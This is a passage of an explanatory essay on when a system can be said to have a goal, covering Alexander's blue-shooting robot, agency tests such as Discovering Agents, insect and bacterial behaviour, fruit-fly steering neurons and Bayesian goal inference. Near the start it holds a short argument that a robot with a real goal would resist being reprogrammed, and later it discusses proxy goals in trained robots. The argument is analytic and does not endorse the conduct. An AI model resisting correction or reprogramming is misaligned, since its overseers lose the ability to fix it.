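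### Can a single mechanism have a goal?

A commenter named Richard replied that having a program doesn't rule out having a goal, any more than being made of atoms does. He described the robot as a control system. In the surroundings its designers had in mind, it controls the number of blue objects, and each shot brings that number closer to the target of zero. If the blue objects are immune to lasers, the robot will fail, but it is still a control system when it meets a disturbance it can't overcome. On this account, the hologram shows only that the robot is not very good at reaching its goal.

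Alexander answered that nothing in the program corresponds to the number of blue objects. He said that a robot that actually had the goal of killing terrorists would do what it could to stop a hacker from making it build cars instead, since otherwise more terrorists would survive. The blue-shooting robot would not resist being reprogrammed.

That is a very demanding standard. A chess program doesn't defend its own code either, because the code isn't part of the game, yet within a game it works around whatever the opponent does. Alexander conceded that the robot had goals by Richard's definition, but added that they were not "context-independent and reflective".

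In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett gave a reason for siding with Alexander that doesn't involve hackers. He argued that we may explain behaviour by a goal only if no single mechanism accounts for the same behaviour. A thermostat that keeps a room at about 68 degrees Fahrenheit has a switch that closes at 66 degrees and opens at 70. This mechanism accounts for everything we might explain by saying that the thermostat wants the room to be at 68. For Bennett, the explanation by a goal is therefore false, whereas Dennett would call it a minimal case of a true one.

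An animal looking for food, by contrast, runs, climbs, digs or keeps still in response to many kinds of sights, sounds and smells. Each of these gives the animal evidence of a way to get food, and we lose that pattern if we describe only muscles and stimuli. Bennett contrasted this with a chameleon that catches a fly with its tongue. The chameleon looks as though it wants the fly, but Bennett thought that if we learned that one simple mechanism linked the fly's position to the tongue's movement, we would say, "Oh, so that's all it was!" Like the chameleon, the blue-shooting robot has one kind of stimulus and one kind of response.

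The philosopher Christopher Peacocke objected that by this rule a creature with only one way of catching flies couldn't be trying to catch them. Bennett replied that it could, if many different clues set off the same movement. If a single kind of stimulus always set it off, he accepted that the creature had no such aim. He also treated this as a matter of degree, so the case for attributing a goal would be stronger for a robot with twenty separate ways of detecting and removing blue objects than for Alexander's robot.

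### A second robot with the same behaviour

In the discussion below Alexander's essay, the computer engineer Wei Dai described a robot that behaves exactly like the first but works differently. It models the world as a flat grid of coloured cells and always predicts that a blue cell will change colour if shot. Its utility function gives a negative value to blue cells, and it shoots because it predicts that shooting will leave fewer of them.

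The second robot's prediction is built in, so it doesn't learn from its failures. It fires through the hologram as often as the first robot does, and it also shoots yellow objects when someone fits the lens. No experiment with projectors or mirrors would distinguish the two robots, but an engineer who could edit their programs would soon find that only the second makes a prediction. If she changed its program so that it predicted each shot would turn the neighbouring cells blue as well, it would stop firing.

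Replacing "blue" with "green" in the first robot's program would make it shoot green objects. The robot therefore comes close to meeting the working criterion for a represented goal, much as the thermostat does with its dial. That criterion is too easy for very simple devices to meet. Unlike the first robot, the second has a step at which the expected effect of a shot determines whether it fires.

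Dennett and Bennett would each have to treat the two robots alike, because both judge a system by patterns in its behaviour. Fodor would have more reason to attribute a goal to the second robot, because a symbol for blue cells helps cause its shots. Block made a similar point with his lookup table.

### When the world has no blue cells in it

Dai introduced his robot to ask what it "actually" wants, given that the real world isn't a flat grid of cells with colours of their own. One commenter answered that it wants fewer blue cells in its grid, in which case altering the camera would work as well as firing the laser. Another thought it wants to take whichever action leaves the fewest blue cells in the world according to its current model, and that this rule may not amount to a coherent goal about the real world. A third said that only people need to worry about such questions, because a person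 can say "I don't really know" and defer to a wiser version of themselves.

In the same year, Peter de Blanc (2011) described the general problem in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. If an agent's goal is defined in terms of its model of the world and the agent later replaces that model, the goal may no longer have a definite meaning. The agent then can't make plans until it resolves the ambiguity. Suppose Dai's robot adopts a better model, in which surfaces reflect light of different wavelengths. A white wall under a blue lamp reflects mostly blue light, and the old utility function doesn't determine whether the wall counts as blue.

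Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, returned to the robot in 2021 and asked how it might work out a better goal. In his version, engineers have trained it by rewarding it for blasting blue objects during surgery. The robot notices that most of these objects are cells of one type, but that some cells of that type aren't blue, some blue cells are of other types, and some of the blue dye is floating loose. It also gets less reward when it blasts too hard. It infers that the reward may be a rough stand-in for destroying cancer cells, becomes more cautious, and consults its programmers. Later it has to allow for biases in their answers.

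Armstrong noted that a trained robot would not do any of this naturally, and that engineers would have to design it in. A robot that learned to pursue the dye instead of the cancer would fit its earlier behaviour just as well. Cancer is the better reading because of what the surgeons wanted, not because of anything about the robot or the colour blue.

### Whose goal is it?

Alexander held that attributing blue-minimisation to the robot confuses two levels. Homeland Security had a goal when it commissioned the robot, but that goal became a "lost purpose" once programmers turned it into code. If the robot got its program from training, another candidate for its goal is the outcome for which training selected it.

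The candidates for a robot's goal can all differ. Suppose a hospital trains a robot to destroy tumour cells dyed blue, then sells it to Homeland Security, which uses it against men in blue uniforms. Its new owners want it to stop terrorists, while its training selected it for destroying tumours. The robot fires at anything its camera detects as blue.

The philosophers Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske gave reasons to take the training seriously. Both held that what an internal state represents depends on a function it acquired through its history, an approach called teleosemantics. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 conference abstract, illustrates this with frogs. If a pattern of brain activity helped ancestral frogs reproduce by carrying information about flies, the same activity in today's frogs represents flies. Dretske also distinguished what triggers a behaviour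 from what caused the trigger to have that effect. Cold air triggers a thermostat to start the boiler, but only because someone wired the thermostat to the boiler. Similarly, blue light triggers the hospital robot's laser because shots at blue things destroyed tumour cells during training.

The robot's blue signal responds to blue objects, to holograms and, with the lens on, to yellow objects. If the signal stands for whatever causes it, it stands for all of these, and the robot can never be mistaken. Fodor called this the disjunction problem, and it resembles Alexander's overfitted goal. According to *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, an encyclopedia article, Dretske used function to separate the causes that determine what a state represents from those that don't. We can use the robot's history to identify its signal's function. The hospital's robot never met a hologram in training, so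 detecting holograms isn't its signal's function, and we can call the wasted shot an error.

*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) favours counting an outcome as a success if outcomes of that kind helped to create or reinforce the behaviour. How precisely this rule identifies the robot's goal depends on the training. If everything blue in the hospital's training was a tumour cell, then "destroy blue things" and "destroy tumour cells" were rewarded on exactly the same occasions, and we can't tell from the record of rewards whether shooting a blue uniform counts as a failure.

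Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, argues that teleosemantics became credible as an account of animals that evolution had selected for feeding and fleeing, and that it loses its force for systems selected for producing adequate language. Teleosemantics applies more easily to the surgical robot than to a language model, because the robot's reward depended on what happened to actual cells. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) argues that the theory explains what a representation is about but assumes an organised system that uses it. The robot's training might therefore tell us what its blue signal represents without showing that the robot represents a goal.

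"Swampman", an imaginary being physically identical to an ordinary person but without the person's history, raises a stranger difficulty. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) discusses why this matters for artificial systems, and reports that the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who also relies on history, accepts that a new Swampman would not immediately represent anything definite. Similarly, suppose a programmer happened to type out exactly the program that the hospital's training had produced for the robot. The two robots would always make identical shots, but only one would have a selected goal. Knowing that goal helps explain why the program exists, but it doesn't improve a prediction made from the program itself.

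*Doing without etiological functions* proposes that an AI system's function depends on the purpose for which people now design, deploy or use it. A chatbot deployed to answer factual questions has that function even if it was trained to predict the next word. On this view, a system's parts can have functions even if nobody understands how they work. Ancient Roman concrete resists seawater because certain minerals in it form tough, plate-like structures. The Romans didn't know this, but forming those structures was still the minerals' function, because it helped give the Romans what they wanted from the concrete. By the same reasoning, the hospital robot's circuits acquired a new function on the day of the sale. Nothing inside the robot changed that day, so this kind of function is a better guide to what the robot is for than to what it will do next.

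For the robot to have a goal of its own, something in the robot would have to make the lens count as a fault. The essay *autonomy as taking responsibility for reference maintenance* describes mechanisms that keep a system's signals tied to the same thing in the world, and argues that they define what it means for the system to be broken or spoofed. For example, a robot might carry a blue card and recalibrate its camera whenever the card looked yellow. Alexander's robot has no such mechanism, so shooting a yellow object isn't a mistake by any standard within the robot.

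### If its actions had different effects

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposed an experimental test that can be applied to each of these candidates. The paper defines an agent as a system that would adopt a different policy if its actions had different effects on the world. A company that sets prices to maximise profit is an agent, because it would choose other prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to them. A rock exactly the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, since it would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

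Their main example is a mouse on the middle square of three. It chooses left or right, but the squares are icy, so it goes the way it chose with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.70, against 0.30 if it chooses left. If the ice gets worse and p falls to 0.25, the two chances swap, and a mouse that knows this should choose left in order to slip right. If the mouse does switch, its choice depends on the effects of that choice. To switch, it has to be able to learn about the change, for example through repeated trials.

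The same method can show whether a system wants something for its own sake or only as a means to something else. If an experimenter starts giving the mouse cheese regardless of where it ends up, and the mouse then stops adjusting to the ice, it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese.

Kenton and colleagues contrast their test with an earlier definition by Orseau and colleagues, under which a system is an agent if its behaviour can be described more briefly by assuming it has an objective. That definition depends only on what the system actually does, so it could wrongly classify the rock as an agent.

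Suppose someone replaces the laser on Alexander's robot with a device that paints whatever it hits blue. The robot keeps firing and covers the room in blue paint, so under this test the finished robot is not an agent. Kenton and colleagues reach the same verdict on a thermostat whose heater has been altered to cool the room. Dai's robot also keeps firing, because its prediction is fixed. To pass, it would have to revise that prediction after seeing the paint. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts the causal definition and adds conditions, including that a system can represent how actions relate to outcomes. Dai's robot can do this and still fails the original test, so predicting an action's consequences is not enough if the system can't update the prediction when it sees what the action actually does.

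The answer changes if we include the designers. If they had known about the paint, they would have written a different program, so the robot and its designers together are an agent. Kenton and colleagues treat trained systems the same way. If someone changes what the shots do during reinforcement learning, training will produce a different policy, so the training process as a whole is an agent. Once the engineers freeze the network, it generally won't adapt, so the network by itself isn't an agent. Kenton and colleagues conclude that much of the goal-directedness of simple agents often comes from the process that created them.

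The word "generally" matters because a network can change its behavior without any change to its weights. If a language model controlled the turret and stopped firing after reading a message about the paint, it would pass the test without being retrained.

A drawback of including the makers is that almost any tool becomes part of an agent, even the rock if a plumber picked it out to fit the pipe. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on which variables a modeller includes. If the model omits a decision, their procedure may label the effects of that decision as decisions. Someone who studied robots from many factories but left out the designers would find that each program suited its laser, and might credit the robots with choosing their programs. If the model omits what an agent ultimately cares about, the procedure labels the immediate causes of that outcome as the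 goal. A model of the hospital that included blue cells but not the patients' health could make the surgeons look like blue-minimizers.

The best way to predict the robot's behavior depends on who will have access to its program. If nobody does, the robot will keep shooting at the hologram until its battery runs out. If engineers watch the recordings every month and update the program, we should expect the robot to start shooting the projector.

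## A wasp, a bacterium and a fly: three ways of combining simple responses

Alexander's robot has only one routine, but even very simple animals have several. How an animal's routines combine determines which disturbances it can overcome. Early in the twentieth century, biologists argued over whether fixed responses could explain why such animals seem to pursue goals.

In *Forced Movements, Tropisms, and Animal Conduct*, the physiologist Jacques Loeb (1918) argued that light simply steers an insect towards a lamp, although the insect looks as though it wants to get there. On his account, brighter light on one eye speeds up chemical reactions in that eye, which tightens the muscles that turn the animal towards that side. Once both eyes receive equal light, the muscles pull equally and the animal travels straight towards the lamp. Loeb called this a tropism, the botanists' word for the way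 a plant bends towards a window. Some insects walk in circles permanently if an experimenter blackens one eye, as one would expect if unequal light turns them, but not if they are trying to get somewhere.

Loeb devoted a chapter to an artificial machine that steered by light, and the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg took the idea much further in *Vehicles* (1984), a book of thought experiments. One of his vehicles has two light sensors at the front, each wired to the motor on the opposite side, and more light makes a motor run faster. Suppose a lamp ahead and to the left gives a reading of 6 on the left sensor and 4 on the right. The right wheel then turns faster than the left, and the vehicle swings towards the lamp, speeds up as it gets nearer, and crashes into it. Braitenberg thought anyone watching would call it aggressive. If an engineer instead wires each sensor to the motor on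 its own side and makes light slow the motors, the vehicle turns towards the lamp and comes to rest in front of it, which Braitenberg called love.

We can predict much of what the aggressive vehicle does by saying that it wants to reach the lamp. If someone moves the lamp or nudges the vehicle off course, its two sensor readings become unequal and it turns back toward the lamp. But if someone switches the lamp off, the vehicle has nothing to steer by. If a pane of glass is in the way, it pushes against the glass forever, like James's iron filings. With one sensor covered, it goes in circles, as Loeb's insects did.

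The zoologist Herbert Spencer Jennings spent years watching single-celled organisms and thought tropisms explained very little of what they did. In *Behavior of the Lower Organisms*, Jennings (1906) reported that many of them turn towards a side fixed by their anatomy, wherever the irritation comes from, and keep changing direction until one direction relieves it. According to the encyclopedia article *Jennings, Herbert Spencer*, he came to regard this as an early form of the "trial and error" that the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan considered fundamental to the development of intelligence.

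Jennings's most striking case was *Stentor*, a trumpet-shaped cell that lives attached to debris inside a tube of mucus and draws in food with a current of water. Jennings added grains of red dye to the current. At first the cell didn't react. Then it bent to one side, and when the grains kept coming, it briefly reversed the current. When that failed, it contracted into its tube for about half a minute. If it met the grains again on coming out, it contracted at once, without bending first. After ten or fifteen minutes it tore itself loose, swam away and built a new tube elsewhere. The grains and the surroundings had stayed the same, so something inside the cell must have changed. Jennings concluded that *Stentor* has at least five internal states, each with its own reaction to the same stimulus.

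Loeb complained that talk of "trial and error" and of vague "physiological states" had never led to an exact quantitative experiment. Later biologists doubted the observations themselves. Gershman, Balbi and colleagues explain in *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells* (2021) that experts largely dismissed the *Stentor* result after two researchers, using a different species, failed to reproduce it. A team that repeated the work on the right species saw the behaviour Jennings had described. Joseph Dexter, one of the team's leaders, told Lab Manager that this should help end "the long-standing confusion".

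The behaviour is real, then, but it doesn't require a purpose. A device that worked through a fixed list of reactions until the irritation stopped would do much the same. But it would have to keep its place in the list, which a reflex can't do, so the device's response would depend on what had already failed as well as on the present stimulus.

Neither Jennings nor Loeb thought that one could predict an animal's behaviour by adding up its reflexes. Jennings objected that reactions vary with the animal's internal state. Loeb objected that the parts of an intact animal inhibit one another, so a part may respond differently when it is connected to the rest. He cited an experiment in which bending a shark's tail to one side made its eyes move, even though its head was held in the same position. Predicting what a set of responses will do requires knowing how they are connected.

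### The wasp that starts again

In a chain, each action produces the cue for the next. The standard example is the digger wasp *Sphex*. She paralyses a cricket with her sting and puts it in a burrow as food for her young. She leaves the cricket at the entrance, goes inside for a moment, comes out and drags the cricket in. If someone moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she brings it back to the entrance and goes in again before dragging it in. In the version the engineer Dean Wooldridge published in 1963, an experimenter did this forty times and the wasp never pulled the cricket straight in.

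Dennett retold this story for thirty years, and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour that looks thoughtful but is mechanical. Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced the story to its source and found that the retellings had left out much of the evidence.

The naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre first reported the experiment in 1879. He moved one wasp's cricket forty times, and her neighbours in the colony were just as persistent. But in a second colony some distance away, the wasps began dragging the cricket straight in after a few attempts. Wasps in a third place behaved like those in the first colony. Fabre, who believed that God had given each species its fixed instincts, treated the persistent wasps as normal.

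Wooldridge's likely source was a 1931 popular biology book by H. G. Wells, Julian Huxley and G. P. Wells. It gives Fabre's forty repetitions and, in the same paragraph, describes an American wasp that George and Elizabeth Peckham had tested. On three days, the wasp stopped making the extra visit after four, four and seven repetitions. Wooldridge left out the Peckhams' results, and later writers relied on his account.

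Jane Brockmann's 1985 test is the most systematic that Keijzer found. She moved the prey of 31 wasps up to fifteen times each. Twelve wasps repeated the visit every time, ten broke the pattern and pulled the prey in, five gave up looking for it, and four failed to finish for other reasons. So the repetition is common but far from universal. It may also serve a purpose. Walter Teschner noticed that some wasps use the visit to turn round inside the burrow, so that they come out head first, ready to grab the prey. To skip the visit, these wasps have to learn to turn somewhere else.

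A chain of responses can cope with one kind of disturbance. If someone moves the cricket, the wasp gets it back by starting again, which is useful on a sandy slope where prey often slides away by itself. The chain fails when the next cue is present but the result that normally accompanies it is missing. Fabre once took the prey and the egg out of a burrow that a wasp was closing. The wasp went in, came out, and carried on sealing the empty chamber. Apparently nothing in her compared what was in the burrow with what should have been there.

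Digger wasps don't always behave like this. The Dutch ethologist Gerard Baerends and his wife studied a related species that feeds its larvae caterpillars over several days. Using plaster nests they could open, they changed the number of caterpillars inside and found that the wasp adjusted how many she brought according to what she had seen on an earlier inspection. She therefore remembered the state of the nest for hours. To have a represented goal, she would also need a separate state representing how the nest should be, such as well stocked. The experiments don't show whether she has one or only a rule connecting what she finds with what she does.

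Keijzer suggested that the story appeals because of how people distinguish agents from objects. In one experiment, people stopped seeing moving shapes as alive when they could start the display themselves. The wasp likewise seems to lose her purpose once an experimenter can make her repeat her behavior whenever he likes. This impression is no better as evidence about goals than the impression of purpose people got from watching Heider and Simmel's triangles.

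The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who also retold the wasp story, built robots that combined simple responses into useful behaviour. In the 1980s he arranged a robot's control program in layers, each connecting sensors to motors. The bottom layer kept the robot from bumping into things, the next made it wander, and a higher one sent it towards distant places. Higher layers could override lower ones, but none used a central plan.

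Herbert, a robot that Jonathan Connell built in Brooks's laboratory, collected empty drinks cans from people's desks. It drove towards anything shaped like a can. When the wheels stopped, the arm began to reach. When something broke an infrared beam between the fingers, the hand closed, and once it had closed, the arm pulled back. The arm responded only to the wheels having stopped, not to a message that the robot had arrived. Because each step depended on the state of the world and not on the step before, someone could put a can straight into the hand and Herbert would take it away, whereas a program that ran through a fixed list of movements would have gone on searching.

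Brooks held that the purpose in such a robot exists only in an observer's description. He was right about Herbert, by the criterion for a represented goal. "It wants cans" predicts what the robot does in an office, but no single part of the robot specifies the target. To make it fetch books, an engineer would have to change how it searches, reaches and grips.

### How a bacterium finds food

In a feedback loop, a system's actions change what it senses, which changes its next action. Braitenberg's vehicle is one example, since turning changes the light on its sensors. A bacterium needs a different method because it is only a few thousandths of a millimetre long, too short to reliably compare conditions at its two ends.

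Jennings described how *Spirillum*, a corkscrew-shaped bacterium, gathers around air bubbles. It swims at random, without turning towards a bubble, until it happens to enter the oxygen-rich water near one. It crosses this water without changing course and reverses when it reaches the far edge. Because every bacterium that enters reverses whenever it starts to leave, bacteria accumulate there.

The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* does something similar. It swims in a fairly straight line, called a run, then tumbles on the spot for about a tenth of a second and sets off in a new, more or less random direction. It tumbles less often when the concentration of food is higher than it was a moment ago, so runs in good directions last longer. In 1972 Robert Macnab and Daniel Koshland showed that bacteria compare concentrations over time. When they suddenly mixed a related species into a uniform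 solution with more attractant, the bacteria swam smoothly for a while, as if they were climbing a gradient.

A small bias in run length is enough to move a bacterium up a gradient. Suppose a bacterium can swim only up or down the gradient, at 20 micrometres a second, and each 0.1-second tumble leaves it facing either way with equal probability. If runs last 1.2 seconds on average going up and 1.0 second going down, an upward run covers 24 micrometres and a downward run 20, so the average gain per run is (24 − 20)/2 = 2 micrometres. A run and its tumble take (1.2 + 1.0)/2 + 0.1 = 1.2 seconds on average, so the bacterium climbs at 2/1.2, or about 1.7 micrometres a second. In a minute it swims about 1,100 micrometres and ends up, on average, 100 micrometres farther up the gradient.

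Individual runs vary so much that after one minute about a third of such bacteria would be lower than where they started. After ten minutes, fewer than one in ten would be. Attributing the goal "get to more food" therefore helps little in predicting the next run, but it predicts well where a population will be in ten minutes.

To notice a slight improvement in both thin and rich surroundings, the bacterium has to get used to whatever level it is in. Receptors on its surface control its tumbling, and the more active they are, the more it tumbles. Attractant makes them less active, while small chemical tags called methyl groups, which enzymes add and remove, make them more active. In a simplified model, the activity is A = m − L, where m is the effect of the tags and L is the effect of the attractant. The tags build up at a rate that depends on how far the activity is below its resting level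 A₀:

dm/dt = k(A₀ − A)

Suppose A₀ is 1, L is 2 and m is 3, so the activity is at its resting level. If L jumps to 2.5, the activity drops to 0.5 and the bacterium tumbles less. The tags then accumulate until m reaches 3.5, which brings the activity back to 1. The bacterium now tumbles as often as before, even though the extra attractant is still there.

Engineers call this integral feedback, because m is a running total, or integral, of past differences from the resting level. According to *A biomolecular proportional integral controller based on feedback regulations of protein level*, Yi and colleagues showed in 2000 that integral feedback accounts for the bacterium's exact return to its baseline. The tags keep changing as long as any difference remains, so the return doesn't depend on the rest of the system being finely tuned.

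The same equation shows how the bacterium senses change. If L rises at a steady rate r, the tags must build up at the same rate, which happens only if the activity stays r/k below its resting level. This shortfall therefore measures how quickly conditions are improving. *Optimal Noise Filtering in the Chemotactic Response of Escherichia coli* accordingly treats perfect adaptation as a consequence of reliable sensing over time.

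Real bacteria are more complicated than the model. Their receptors respond to proportional changes, so a rise from 100 units to 110 has roughly the same effect as a rise from 10 to 11 (*Autonomous and Assisted Control for Synthetic Microbiology*). Dufour, Fu and colleagues (2014) note in *Limits of Feedback Control in Bacterial Chemotaxis* that the return to rest is guaranteed only if the input stays constant, and a swimming bacterium keeps changing its own input. Most species also have more elaborate pathways than *E. coli* (Hamadeh, Roberts and colleagues, 2011, *Feedback Control Architecture and the Bacterial Chemotaxis Network*).

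The loop has a target of sorts, A₀, but it is a level of receptor activity, not a place or an amount of food. Raising it would make the bacterium tumble more often everywhere without sending it anywhere new. The methyl groups carry information about the recent past. Food is therefore only an as-if goal for the bacterium, by the criterion for a represented goal.

Even so, the bacterium can recover if something knocks it off course, if the source of food moves, or if the background concentration changes. Jennings observed that when it runs into a solid object, it sets off in another direction. Enough random turns will usually take it round. It therefore has some of Romeo's ability to reach the same end by different routes, but without any idea of that end. It can't cope with a misleading signal, however. When the botanist Wilhelm Pfeffer added a mercury compound to a weak potassium solution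 that attracts bacteria, they kept swimming in, though the mixture killed them immediately.

### A fly that keeps a heading

A bacterium has no preferred direction in water where the chemical concentration is the same everywhere. A fruit fly, by contrast, can walk in one direction by keeping a landmark such as the sun at a constant angle, and it can return to that direction after being turned away. To do this, it needs to know both which way it is facing and which way it intends to go.

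Mussells Pires, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Converting an allocentric goal into an egocentric steering signal*, found signals for both in the fly's brain. They fixed each fly in place on a small ball floating on air, surrounded by a screen showing a blue bar. When the fly turned the ball, the bar moved across the screen as the sun would appear to move if the fly had really turned. Hungry, warm flies in this apparatus often walk hundreds of body lengths in one direction, and different flies choose different directions.

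EPG neurons act as a compass. The most active ones form a bump of activity whose position in the brain matches the direction the fly is facing. FC2 neurons also have a bump. Both bumps stay still while the fly walks straight, so correlation alone can't show which stands for the heading and which for the goal. To tell the bumps apart, the researchers suddenly moved the bar 90 degrees, as if the fly had been spun round. The EPG bump moved by about 90 degrees, while the FC2 bump, on average, stayed where it was. The fly then turned until the bar was back at its old angle.

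This result came only from trials in which the fly turned back, because in the others the researchers couldn't assume that its goal had stayed the same. In the next experiment, which didn't depend on that assumption, they gave FC2 neurons a light-sensitive protein and used a laser to create a bump at one of two places, about half the width of the brain region apart. If the position of the bump sets the goal, the fly should switch between roughly opposite headings. The headings differed by 166 degrees on average, and flies without the protein did not switch in this way.

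The FC2 signal is close to a textbook case of a represented goal. It carries information about the target heading, it is separate from the compass and from the cells that steer, and moving it makes the fly head in another direction. But FC2 may not be where the fly stores its goal. Mussells Pires and colleagues saw the bump drift at times while the fly's longer-term heading seemed unchanged. They suggest that the memory could lie in the connections onto the FC2 cells, and that these cells pass it on.

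### How the fly turns two headings into one turn

The comparison takes place in 24 cells called PFL3 neurons, half of which promote turns to the left and half to the right. *A connectome of the Drosophila central complex reveals network motifs* (2021) had suggested this role from a map of the wiring, before anyone had recorded from the cells as flies steered. Each cell receives a heading signal and a goal signal. Mussells Pires and colleagues found that its firing rate was close to

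f(cos(H − Hₚ) + d cos(G − Gₚ))

where H is the fly's heading, G is its goal, Hₚ and Gₚ are the heading and goal that the cell responds to most, d is the relative strength of the goal signal, and f is a curve that converts input into firing.

If f were a straight line, the cells would only add their inputs, and the totals for the left and right groups would always be equal, because high values in some cells would cancel low ones in others. Suppose f squares its input, which is simpler than the real curve but works similarly. Squaring the sum of the heading and goal signals produces a term that multiplies the two signals together. The left and right groups receive copies of the heading signal shifted in opposite directions, so the sum of these products in the right group minus the sum in the left is proportional to sin(G − H), with angles measured clockwise.

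Suppose a fly's target direction is 90 degrees (east). If it faces 60 degrees, the signal is sin 30° = 0.5, and the fly turns right. If it faces 120 degrees, the signal is −0.5, and it turns left. At 90 degrees the signal is zero and the fly goes straight. But the signal is also zero at 270 degrees, when the fly is facing exactly the wrong way. Engineers call this problem false nulling, and know it from motors that turn a device to a chosen angle.

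Westeinde, Kellogg and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming a head direction signal into a goal-oriented steering command*, looked for false nulling in flies and didn't find it. Flies facing away from their goal turned quickly. Another group of neurons, PFL2, seems to explain this, because they are most active when the fly faces the wrong way. When the researchers activated these cells, the flies turned, often in unpredictable directions, and those that had been walking forwards stepped back. In their model, PFL2 activity amplifies any slight difference between left and right, so the fly turns fast when it is far off course and gently when it is nearly on course.

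Other experiments support the link from PFL3 cells to turning. Mussells Pires and colleagues saw the difference between the two sides change about a tenth of a second before the fly turned. When they stimulated one side, the fly usually turned toward that side. Stimulating a similar-looking type of cell had no such effect.

The attribution "it wants to go east" still quite often fails to predict what the fly does. In one analysis, Westeinde and colleagues counted 157 of 701 jumps of 90 degrees by the bar as corrected. They suggest that the brain can strengthen or weaken the inputs to the steering cells, which would make the fly more or less committed to its goal. The fly also depends on its compass, so it can store a target and still be wrong about where it is. In these experiments only the bar had moved, but the fly "corrected" for a turn it had not made.

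It does allow the animal to carry on after the original stimulus has gone. Mussells Pires and colleagues blew air at flies from one direction for 30 seconds, and the flies turned into the wind. They then switched the air off and moved the bar by 180 degrees. The flies typically turned to face where the wind had come from, and some did this for all six wind directions. Flies whose compass neurons could not send signals still faced into the wind while it blew, but didn't return to that direction afterwards. The two groups behaved alike while the air was on, so only the test with the air off could show that the second group had just a response to the wind.

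No single PFL3 cell has a goal. Each responds in a fixed way to the signals it receives, and none contains the direction of the turn. When the researchers silenced roughly ten of the 24, the flies could still hold all but about one of the six headings on average, as their model predicted. At least in this small case, parts that respond by fixed rules make up a system with a represented goal, because one of the signals they respond to stands for a target.

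The fly keeps its reflexes alongside this system. *Neural circuit mechanisms for steering control in walking Drosophila* (2025) describes a neuron, DNa02, that helps the fly turn. This neuron receives the goal-directed signal from the PFL3 cells as well as signals triggered by smells and temperature changes. Someone who sees a fly turn left therefore can't tell from the turn alone whether it is returning to its course or responding to a smell.

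## A mouse looking for cheese: calculating how well a goal explains behaviour

Researchers found the fly's goal by recording from its brain. Someone watching a mouse in a maze can usually see only its movements, which might come from a desire for cheese, a fixed rule about when to turn, or chance. Several research groups have made Dennett's intentional stance quantitative by devising ways to calculate how well each explanation fits the movements.

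### Working back from a path to a goal

A planner starts with a goal and works out which actions will achieve it. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed that people understand one another by doing this in reverse. An observer starts with the actions, asks how probable each possible goal would have made them, and combines the answer with how likely each goal was to begin with. Bayes' rule gives the result:

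P(goal | actions, surroundings) ∝ P(actions | goal, surroundings) × P(goal | surroundings)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the last step is to scale the probabilities of all the goals to add up to 1. To calculate the first term on the right, Baker and colleagues assume that a walker usually takes an efficient route but sometimes strays.

How well we can infer a walker's goal from their path depends on which other routes they could have taken. Suppose a walker starts at the left of a room and is heading for either A, in the top right corner, or B, in the bottom right. Between them and both goals is a wall with a gap in it. The shortest route to A goes round the top of the wall, and the shortest route to B goes through the gap. Suppose also that 90 per cent of walkers heading for A go round the wall, compared with 20 per cent of those heading for B. If the two goals were equally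 likely at the start, someone who goes round the wall is heading for A with probability 0.9/(0.9 + 0.2), or about 82 per cent. If the wall had no gap, everyone would have to go round it, and the two goals would remain equally likely.

People seem to reason in much the same way. Baker and colleagues told 16 volunteers that they would see aliens moving towards goals marked A, B and C. They stopped each film partway through and asked how likely each goal was. The volunteers thought B less likely when an alien went round a wall with a gap in it than when the wall was solid. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.97 with a model in which aliens occasionally change goals, and 0.82 with a model in which each alien keeps a single goal.

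A much cruder rule, that an alien wants whatever it last moved towards, reached 0.96, because in most of the films the last step and the whole path pointed to the same goal. The rule failed when the latest steps fitted A and B equally well. The volunteers considered that the alien had passed up the gap and rated A nearly twice as likely as B, while under the rule the two were about equally likely.

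These correlations measure how well a model predicts people's attributions, which may be wrong, as they were for Heider and Simmel's triangles. The experimenters had also told the volunteers beforehand that every alien was heading for a goal. Inverse planning assumes this too, so if it were applied to a marble rolling across the floor, it would still pick the most likely destination on its list.

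### Agent or device?

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) added the possibility that the system has no goal and just responds to what is in front of it. In the paper's tests, a triangle moves one square at a time through a small maze containing four coloured balloons.

On the agent hypothesis, the triangle is trying to reach one of the balloons. At each step it takes a best move towards that balloon with probability 1 − ε, and some other move with probability ε. On the device hypothesis, the triangle follows a fixed table of responses, again with occasional errors. The table gives a move for each combination of what is directly ahead (a wall, an empty square or a balloon of one of the four colours) and which way the triangle last moved. There are 24 such combinations and four possible moves for each, so there are 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, possible tables.

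Orseau and colleagues work out how probable each goal makes the observed path, and average over the goals and error rates to get M(agent). They average over the possible responses in the same way to get M(device). Since they treat the two hypotheses as equally likely at the outset, Bayes' rule reduces to:

P(agent | path) = M(agent) / (M(agent) + M(device))

The averaging penalises a hypothesis that could have fit almost anything. Some table will fit nearly any path, but there are so many tables that each one gets very little weight.

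The results are negative log likelihoods. A lower number means the path was more probable under the hypothesis, and each difference of 1 corresponds to a factor of about 2.7 in probability. For a triangle that ran in circles for 25 steps, the figures were 18.01 for the device hypothesis and 37.48 for the agent hypothesis, so the path was e^19.47, or roughly 290 million, times as probable under the device hypothesis. This is because a few rules about turning are enough to produce a circle, whereas a triangle that wanted a balloon would have gone to it.

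For a triangle that went straight to the magenta balloon, the figures were 18.16 for a device and 11.31 for an agent. This path was therefore e^6.85, or about 940, times as probable for an agent as for a device, so the probability that the triangle is an agent is 940/941, or 99.9 per cent.

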